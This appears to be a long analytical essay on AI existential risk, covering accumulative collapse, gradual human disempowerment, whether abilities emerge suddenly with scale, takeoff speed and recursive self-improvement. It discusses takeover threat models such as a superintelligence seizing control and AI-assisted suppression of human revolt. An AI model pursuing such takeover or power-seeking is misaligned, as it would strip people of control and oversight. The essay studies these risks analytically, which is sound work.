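In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh looks at what happens to the society that uses AI systems, whereas the treacherous turn and the steady rise are claims about what the systems can do. She uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the conventional view, which treats existential risk from AI as the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history".

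Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually wear down society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Researchers usually class these disruptions, such as AI-generated propaganda and mass unemployment, as social or ethical problems and discuss them separately from existential risk. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation hides how such problems can lead to an existential catastrophe. She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

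### From local trouble to collapse

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. A small disturbance spreads between connected parts, and feedback can amplify it until the whole system changes state. For instance, a fault in one AI model might corrupt the data that other automated systems rely on, and their errors would then spread further.

On the decisive path, all the disturbance comes from one superintelligent system with access to nearly everything. Each gain in computing power makes it better at gaining more, and nothing in society can check it. On the accumulative path, many AI systems each disturb a few sectors. Society can correct the early disruptions, but they use up its capacity to correct more, so later ones are more likely to make each other worse.

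She illustrates this view with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, propaganda tailored to each person has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth.

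An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. Riots follow, and years of faked news have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario shows how each earlier harm could make the blackout worse, but its trigger is an awkward fit for the hypothesis that a modest shock can bring down a weakened society. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it's hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the accumulated damage and how much from the attack.

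### A threshold that lies in society

The accumulative view combines parts of the other two. Harms build up gradually, as people who expect a steady rise would predict, but the collapse is abrupt. The tipping point is a property of society and moves as society becomes less resilient.

Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than the kind that comes once a century. Its risk of collapse is then about 1% a year. If AI weakens it until a once-a-decade shock would be enough, the risk rises to about 10% a year. This increase may be smooth, even though any collapse would be sudden.

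This risk can grow even if AI does not become more capable. The same models could spread into more hospitals, banks and power companies while the staff who know how to work without them retire. A graph of risk against capability alone would not show this change. Narayanan and Kapoor also say the danger comes from handing over power, but in this view it can build up through many small transfers, each of which seems safe.

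No test of a single model could locate such a threshold. A test might show that a model almost never makes a serious mistake, but not how many essential services would fail together if the model went offline. Incident reports could miss the problem too. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harm can develop through repeated use and feedback without any single event clearly breaking a rule. It adds that people pay more attention to specific catastrophes than to this sort of harm because specific catastrophes are easier to imagine.

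The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a small precedent from finance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes how a single large sell order set off further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. American share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value within minutes, although the move to automated trading had taken years. The crash shows that gradual adoption can create the conditions for a sudden failure. It does not support the claim that such failures are permanent, because prices rebounded in less than half an hour.

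### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow path to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. People influence large institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't run without them. A company that treats its workers badly enough may lose them, and a government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to serve human interests.

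In the economy, people lose their wages first and then their role in business decisions. With less money to spend, they have less say over what companies produce. In culture, AI systems create more and more of what people read and watch, and the material that spreads best may exploit human weaknesses. A state that relies on AI for its revenue, administration and security can govern effectively while paying little attention to its citizens. Losses in one area make losses in the others harder to resist. For instance, companies that gain economic power can use it to shape laws and public opinion, and the new laws may speed up automation.

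No single step looks catastrophic, because each one makes sense to whoever takes it. A firm that replaces its accountants with AI cuts its costs, and its rivals must follow or lose business. A ministry that automates benefit claims pays people sooner. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that this could happen even while people stay involved. Teams of humans and AI might produce work that reflects human values less well than the work of people alone, yet outcompete them by being more efficient.

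This is also why Kulveit and colleagues don't think aligning each AI system would be enough. The firm's AI accountant could do exactly what the firm wants and still add to the pressure on other firms to replace their staff. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose their share of power but may still grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet even their basic needs.

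The two accounts therefore rely on different mechanisms. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI weakens institutions until they break. In gradual disempowerment, institutions can function better than ever but stop serving people's interests. A society could avoid one outcome while heading for the other. For example, backup systems and well-defended power grids would make a collapse less likely, but they might also help an economy run smoothly once it no longer needs people.

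They also differ over why nobody can undo the damage. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a wider collapse, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent, since societies recovered from Covid-19. In her scenario, societies lose the capacity for a joint response, which makes recovery harder, but survivors might still rebuild over decades or centuries.

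Gradual disempowerment explains irreversibility more directly, since people would lose the means to change course. Sienicki and Sienicki separate two conditions that must both hold: people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they have no realistic way of regaining it. Even then, people could remain numerous and prosperous, with elected governments still formally in charge. If gradual disempowerment has a threshold, it is the point at which people can no longer realistically regain their influence, and this point could pass without any dramatic event.

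### What a focus on decisive events leaves out

Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics applies Kasirzadeh's distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She is replying to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who describe four ways humanity could survive the development of powerful AI, any one of which is enough in their model. Technical limits could stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, people could ban it, its goals could turn out to be compatible with human survival, or safety measures could reliably contain it.

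Vredenburgh objects that this holds only for decisive risk. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, no superintelligence could seize control, but risk could still accumulate as companies and governments built existing AI into everything.

She also doubts that an accident would prompt a ban in time. She draws on the example of financial crises, which no single powerful bank causes. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to trigger stricter rules, and the system withstood shocks until reserves fell too low. This is a problem for Christiano's expectation that weaker AI systems will give society useful warnings, because the better a system absorbs small failures, the less people learn from them about how fragile it has become.

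Caution by politicians may not help either. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that which policies this rules out depends on how many decisions they consider at once. Suppose a government has to decide whether to approve 1,000 uses of AI, each of which adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. If it considers them one at a time, it will approve each one, because the benefits are clear and the risk is negligible. Together, they would carry a risk of almost 10%. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess the uses separately or together. Decisive risk can have the same structure if each slightly more advanced model adds a little danger.

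She suggests testing the resilience of the whole system, as central banks do when they check whether banks could meet their obligations after a sudden shock. A similar test for AI might assess how a country's hospitals would cope if their AI systems failed for a week. Such a test could reveal weaknesses before an accident does, though she says researchers have yet to develop good ways of measuring how vulnerable societies are to AI.

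### Where the case is weak

The biggest weakness of the accumulative argument is that nobody has measured most of its causal links. Propaganda plausibly makes people less willing to cooperate in a blackout, but the argument depends on whether that effect is large enough to turn a crisis into a collapse. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for other work to set and says that models of the feedback still need to be checked against historical data and experiments. Chin's analysis also maps a path for gradual loss of control, but it assigns no probabilities.

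She sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be fair, since nobody has measured the chance of a treacherous turn either, but the lack of a measurement for one hypothesis is not evidence for the other. Gradual disempowerment is somewhat easier to track. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of human influence, and economists already record one of them, the share of national income that goes to workers. A fall in that share would show that people were losing economic power, but not that the loss was permanent.

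Another objection is that societies adapt. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what new technology does to them and organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and film and television writers demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries with different laws and welfare systems to develop differently, which makes a uniform slide into disempowerment less likely. He allows for a "social singularity", in which the mere expectation of superhuman AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. Society could then change abruptly while the technology was still improving smoothly.

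This objection is strong against a story in which everyone passively watches the decline, but resistance doesn't always make a society safer. Jedlička himself expects that it could lead to violent conflict, and in Kasirzadeh's scenario unrest helps cause the collapse. Resistance also needs leverage. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, and gradual disempowerment removes that need. Kulveit and colleagues expect that by then AI-assisted security forces will be able to suppress a revolt. People would therefore have to push back early, when the harm is still mild and the benefits of AI are obvious. Jedlička accepts that past success at correcting course doesn't guarantee future success, since only societies that survived can cite such a record.

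The accumulative view is also hard to test, because a great deal of trouble from AI would look like the predicted build-up, while little trouble may mean that the weakness is hidden, as it was in the banks. Kasirzadeh answers a related complaint, that the process is too complex to predict, by saying that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring. But monitoring can test the hypothesis only if its supporters say beforehand which results would count against it.

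If AI is wearing down society's resilience, shocks of similar size should do more damage and take longer to repair in the places that rely on AI most, once other differences are accounted for. If recovery instead became faster as AI spread, perhaps because AI helped engineers restore power or banks detect fraud, that would be evidence against the fragility account. It would not be evidence against gradual disempowerment, since an economy could recover quickly from every shock and still need people less and less. If workers kept their share of income and voters kept their control over governments even after AI had taken over most of the work, that would be evidence against gradual disempowerment.

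## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from human evolution that steady growth can end in a sudden leap in ability. Language models allow a partial test of this idea because developers have trained similar models at many sizes, which researchers can compare on the same tasks. If larger models often suddenly gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, a dangerous ability could also appear without a weaker version to give warning.

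Early evidence seemed to favour sudden jumps in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of emergent abilities, meaning tasks on which small models score near chance and larger ones score well above it. They took results from earlier work on five families of models and plotted each model's score against the amount of computation used to train it.

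One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. Another example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

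Wei and colleagues also describe a test of word meanings on which even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without a major change to that design, so GPT-3's failure was poor evidence about what a larger model could do.

The model size at which an ability appears can change as training methods improve. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had scored close to chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

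### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. The arithmetic test gives a point only if the whole answer is right, so an answer with one wrong digit scores zero, the same as nonsense.

Suppose a task has L steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, whatever happens on the others. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and the whole task with probability

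P(success) = p^L.

| Success on each step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

The slope of this curve is L × p^(L−1). For a ten-step task, raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the success rate when p is 50%, but about 9 points when p is near 99%. A model can therefore get better at the individual steps for a long time while its success rate on the whole task barely rises, and then seem to learn the task all at once.

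The GPT-3 results on three-digit addition fit this pattern. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of each score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. It roughly doubled each time, but the first doubling took about twice as many parameters and the second about thirteen times as many. By this rough measure, progress relative to model size slowed between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, the same range in which the test score seemed to jump.

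By the same formula, raising success from 10% to 90% on any task of ten or more steps requires the error rate per step to fall about twentyfold. Longer tasks become possible later, but the rise takes about the same proportional fall in errors, so it is no sharper. If each new model halved the error rate, the rise would take four or five models. It would look like a single jump only if one model cut errors by far more than half, or if nobody tested the models in between.

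Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, counting the corrections each answer needed. The apparent jumps became smooth improvements. They also gave the models many more questions and found that even the smallest model sometimes got a whole answer right. Earlier tests had too few questions to distinguish a very low success rate from zero.

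Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that produced many of the claimed cases of sudden ability. Over 92% of those cases used one of two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target text exactly. The other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and otherwise gives zero. Under this second rule, a model that raises the right option from 30% to 36% still scores zero if another option has 37%, but it gets full marks if the right option reaches 38%. When they rescored the LaMDA models using the probabilities themselves, the jumps disappeared.

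The researchers could also create jumps by changing how they scored models. Image-recognition models usually improve smoothly, but an "emergent" ability appeared when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly.

The 92% figure describes which scoring rules the claimed jumps appeared under. It doesn't prove that every one of those jumps was an illusion or that the other 8% were real. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. They also acknowledge that errors on different steps aren't independent. For instance, if a model notices and fixes half its mistakes, a 10% error rate per step becomes 5%, and its success rate on ten steps rises from 35% to 60%.

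Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They warned that scoring by exact match could hide gradual improvement, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the probability models gave to correct answers rose well before their scores did. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't explain why a model's individual steps become better than chance in the first place. This objection still has some force, because the formula explains how a smooth rise in p produces a steep rise in success but doesn't establish that p rises smoothly.

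### Sudden changes during training

The best evidence for real jumps comes from watching a single model learn. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, small mechanisms that continue patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", an induction head looks back to the earlier "Mrs", finds what followed it and makes "Dalloway" more likely as the next word. This works for any repeated sequence, including random ones, so the model hasn't just memorised common phrases.

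Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Early on, every model with more than one layer went through a brief period in which induction heads formed and the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They measured this skill by how much lower the model's error was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th (a token is a word or part of a word). *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that the change happened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and that the gap grew from under 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error, to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct token about 50% more probability late in the passage than early on, compared with at most 16% more before the change.

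All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, because prediction error is a continuous measure. When the team altered the models' design so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the skill. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, so other mechanisms may contribute.

Simpler experiments show the same abruptness. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a model's error falls suddenly to almost nothing, and its accuracy reaches 99.99%, just as the induction mechanism forms. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) recounts a related phenomenon called grokking, in which small networks learning arithmetic can memorise their training examples, fail on new ones for a long time and then abruptly start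 getting them right. The paper's own experiment adds little, since it follows one tiny model learning to spell words from Shakespeare.

These jumps happen over training time, whereas Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes. Induction heads form early in training in models of every size above one layer, so comparing two finished models would usually show no jump, because both would already have the heads. The results show that a network can reorganise abruptly, but not that the next larger model will do something the last one couldn't. A developer who runs safety tests on a model halfway through training could still miss an ability that appears soon afterwards.

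A single general skill may also explain many of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that tests of emergent abilities are confounded by in-context learning, which lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. If they are right, the list overstates how many separate abilities have appeared unexpectedly.

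Part of the dispute is about the word "emergent". Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergence in science means a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description of the system, and that it need not be abrupt. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, holds that emergence is real and that arguments about scoring don't address what it is. Neither position implies that danger increases suddenly. A model could gradually acquire an ability that nobody intended to teach it, and surprise its developers only because they hadn't tested for it.

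### When an average hides two groups

Most comparisons of model sizes rely on one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 small models at each size, varying only the random seed, which determines a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

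At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. But someone who trained only one model at each size could see either a smooth line or a sudden jump, depending on luck.

Suppose 40% of models at one size score 90% and the rest score zero. At the next size, 60% score 90% and the rest still score zero. The average score, which no individual model comes close to, rises only from 36% to 54%, but the most common score goes from zero to 90%.

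The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error. This is a problem for the view that better scoring will always smooth out a jump. The large differences between models of the same size are also a problem for the view that each ability appears at a fixed model size.

Zhao and colleagues did find a threshold. With the network's width held fixed, no model with fewer than three layers did well on the longer sums. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, but most runs still failed until the models were larger. A developer who trained only one model at each size could therefore easily put the threshold too high.

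The team also tested a version of the language model Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset its final layers to random values 80 times and trained it further on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. Some of the resulting models scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, the model scored roughly 25% or better in every run.

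This split mainly reflects learning how to fill in an exam, which is far from a dangerous skill, and the models are tiny by current standards. Nobody can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times to see whether its abilities vary in the same way. If they do, a reassuring test of one model is weaker evidence about the next one than developers might assume, even when the new model is no larger.

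### Why smooth in hindsight is not predictable in advance

Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, drew a hopeful conclusion from Schaeffer and colleagues' work, under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". That goes further than the evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth curves for existing models on tasks that researchers had already identified, but a forecaster has to choose the task and the measure before the larger model exists.

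The record of such forecasts is mixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study, also led by Lourie, which found that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. Larger models do worse on some tasks, and on others performance falls and then recovers as models grow. Lourie and colleagues say better scoring removes some but not all of this irregularity.

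A more promising approach is to use pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text. Lourie and colleagues report another 2025 result, that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size and design. Kendiukhov describes a similar view, in which performance on a hard task stays no better than random guessing until the loss falls low enough.

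This result is of limited use for judging danger. A developer who has tested one model knows roughly what another with the same loss can do. But when a new model reaches a lower loss than any before it, there is no earlier model to compare it with. Developers also change their training data between generations, and the result holds only when the data stays the same.

Even the loss is hard to forecast from small experiments. Lourie and colleagues used models of 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of a 268-million-parameter model. They saw no regular pattern when they tried only 4 or 16 training configurations at each size, and needed 256 for an accurate forecast. Even then, they warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate to larger models. GPT-3, from 2020, was more than 600 times the size of the largest model in this experiment.

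Forecasters can also train a small model directly on the task. Snell and others (2024), cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that this can make an ability appear at a smaller scale, which suggests that some small models have the capacity for a task but have seen too few examples of it. A developer could use such training to preview what a larger model will do without it. For a dangerous ability, though, the developer would have to name the ability in advance and deliberately teach it to a model.

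Long tasks magnify uncertainty about how reliably a model completes each step. Suppose researchers make a narrow forecast that the next model will get each step right 95% to 99% of the time. Its predicted success rate would be 60% to 90% on a ten-step task, but 8% to 61% on a fifty-step task, so they couldn't say whether it would usually fail or usually succeed on the longer one.

Testing small models on the full task doesn't help much. A model that gets each step right half the time completes ten steps about once in a thousand attempts. About nine times out of ten, a test with 100 attempts would show no successes, the same result as for a model with no ability at all. Scoring each step separately avoids this problem, but only if the testers know what the steps are. Wei and colleagues think nobody is likely to know the full range of tasks a language model can do when prompted.

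A sudden change can also be easier to predict than a gradual one. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified model and found that the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the length of the text the model reads at once, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long. A researcher who knows this rule can estimate when the sudden change will come. No comparable rule exists for the abilities that worry safety researchers.

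### When only the finished task does harm

Schaeffer and colleagues' smoother scores give partial credit, but many kinds of harm require every step to succeed. An intruder who completes nine of the ten steps needed to shut down a power station hasn't shut it down. For such a task, an all-or-nothing score is a good guide to what a model can do, even though it tracks the model's improvement poorly. This is one reason testers set models multi-step cyberattacks.

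The steep rise in success is therefore real, even if nothing inside the model has changed suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that several human faculties each had to become good enough before they worked together, and the formula p^L describes a simple case of that. Under this formula, success can rise steeply without the model gaining a missing piece. The rise is still continuous, so a model that is nearly good enough will sometimes succeed, and people who look for those successes can find them.

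The chance of success rises much more steeply with capability if an attacker can keep trying. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of succeeding in a single attempt, but a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. To go from a 10% to a 90% chance of at least one success, the error rate per step must fall about twentyfold with a single attempt, but only two-and-a-half-fold with ten. One new model could easily achieve the smaller improvement. These figures assume that failures have no consequences and unrelated causes. An attack that alerts the victim's security staff may leave no second chance, and a model that fails because it doesn't understand the target will probably fail again for the same reason.

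If a skilled criminal handles the two steps that the model usually gets wrong, the task also becomes possible long before the model could finish it alone. Other harms don't require completing a long series of steps. A model that writes slightly more convincing scam messages will deceive slightly more people, so partial credit is the right way to score it.

Developers who want early warning therefore need to measure both how often a model completes a whole attack and how often it succeeds at each step. In a ten-step attack, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 70% raises the chance of completing the attack only from 0.1% to 3%, so the model will seem to have barely changed if developers record only completed attacks. A later rise from 90% to 95% per step raises the chance of completion from 35% to 60%, which developers may miss if they record only the average success rate per step.

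## Whether AI progress over time is smooth or jumps

AI progress over time could jump even if abilities grew smoothly with model size, because developers also buy more chips, improve their training methods and give models new tools. Arguments about takeoff beyond human-level AI often confuse the shape of this progress with its speed. A continuous takeoff passes through every level of capability, but could take a century or a month.

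### What counts as a slow takeoff

The usual labels for an AI takeoff describe its speed. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano instead calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, about six times the recent rate of roughly 3%. If one-year doublings followed soon afterwards, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

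Steady technical progress can still count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* notes that AI might have little effect on total output until it is close to transforming it. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and that part quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3%. World output grows by 6% in the first year, 14% in the second and 42% in the third, and more than doubles in the fourth. When the first one-year doubling begins, late in the third year, output has risen by only about two-thirds in four years. The takeoff is therefore fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI's part of the economy grew by the same factor every year.

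Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, says the disagreement is mostly about whether weaker systems will transform the world before anyone builds powerful general AI. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky's main forecast was that the economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until a superintelligence killed everyone. He also objected to Christiano's claim that AI has a larger impact sooner in a slow takeoff. That claim holds if both sides agree on when superintelligence will arrive, but Yudkowsky said people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects at a later date than people who expect a fast one.

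Both forecasts allow for an ordinary-looking economy at first, so we can't yet use GDP to tell which is right. Much of the debate was about precedents. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. He asked whether Yudkowsky would expect chess programs' strength to jump noticeably on a graph when developers added neural networks. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar argument from 2008, when Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that AI would develop gradually, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with each invention leading to others. Because either side can find precedents that suit it, there is good reason to count them rather than rely on a few examples.

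### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* collected candidates for sudden progress, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. It then chose a measure for each, such as how much cotton one person could gin in a day, and looked for historical data. It expressed the size of a jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a measure had been improving by 2 units a year and one invention added 240, the jump was worth 120 years.

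*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly produced jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and another five produced jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Large jumps do happen, but the study doesn't show how often, because the researchers looked for technologies that were likely to have jumped. AI Impacts says its figures give at most a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

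*A prior for technological discontinuities* discusses a separate count in which 12 of 50 technologies (24%) had a big discontinuity. AI Impacts found at least one large jump in 32% of its trends. If only a third of those 12 technologies would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, as the author supposes, the rate falls to 4 in 50, or 8%. The chance of a large jump in any particular decade should be lower than these rates, because they cover the whole recorded history of a trend.

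### Three measures of recent AI progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) list the best score as 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Progress sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the trend at 14 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump by AI Impacts' measure would be a single release that added about 140 points, more than three times the total rise since GPT-4.

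METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. METR then began to run out of tasks. It put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes values above 16 hours as unreliable with the current task set.

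ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was 0.5% in March 2026 and 30% on 24 July. The foundation's paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 62.7% on 3 September. The same model scored 99.9% that day with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which included features that OpenAI had designed. The 37-point difference came from the harness, and only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores.

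One steady process could make the index look like a straight line, the time horizon like rapidly accelerating growth and the puzzle score like a jump. Suppose the index rises by 5 points every four months, every 5 points double the time horizon, and the odds of solving a hard new puzzle (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) triple every month.

| Month | Index | Time horizon | Puzzle score |
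|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 30 minutes | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 150 | 1 hour | 0.5% |
| 8 | 155 | 2 hours | 29% |
| 12 | 160 | 4 hours | 97% |
| 16 | 165 | 8 hours | over 99.9% |

The puzzle score barely moves while the puzzles are far too hard, rises quickly as capability passes their difficulty, and stops rising when there are none left to solve. The real scores fit this pattern fairly well. If we treat each score as a probability, the odds of success roughly tripled every month from March to late July, then rose almost fourfold in the six weeks to early September, a slightly slower pace. But three scores aren't enough to establish a pattern.

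Epoch AI's index is smooth partly because it combines many tests, which averages out the jumps on any one of them. How much capability a point represents is also a convention. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as the exponential of the index, so each point multiplies it by about 2.7. On that scale, gaining 14 points in a year is more than a millionfold increase. Better evidence against a jump is that leading models have so far scored fairly close to the trend set by earlier ones.

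### The critical value for self-improvement

Forecasters who expect this trend to break usually expect AI-driven research to break it. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI-driven research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The usual explanation is recursive self-improvement, which is the strongest candidate for a real threshold in AI progress because the mathematics of its feedback contains one.

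The term "recursive self-improvement" is vague. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Some feedback clearly exists already, so the threshold depends on how strong the feedback is.

Suppose AI systems do all of a developer's research and the number of chips stays fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more research than the last. Researchers use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency doubles research effort, but keeping the same pace requires effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1,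 keeps a constant pace if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues write the growth of software efficiency A as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is research effort, λ measures how much extra researchers add, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. If AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Their example uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39, and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The table compares it with a case where λ = 0.7 and β = 1, and with the case where r is exactly 1.

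| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effort needed to keep the pace | 2.7 times | 2 times | 1.65 times |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 24 months | 4.5 months | 16 days |
| All nine doublings | 9 years | 3.4 years | 1.4 years |

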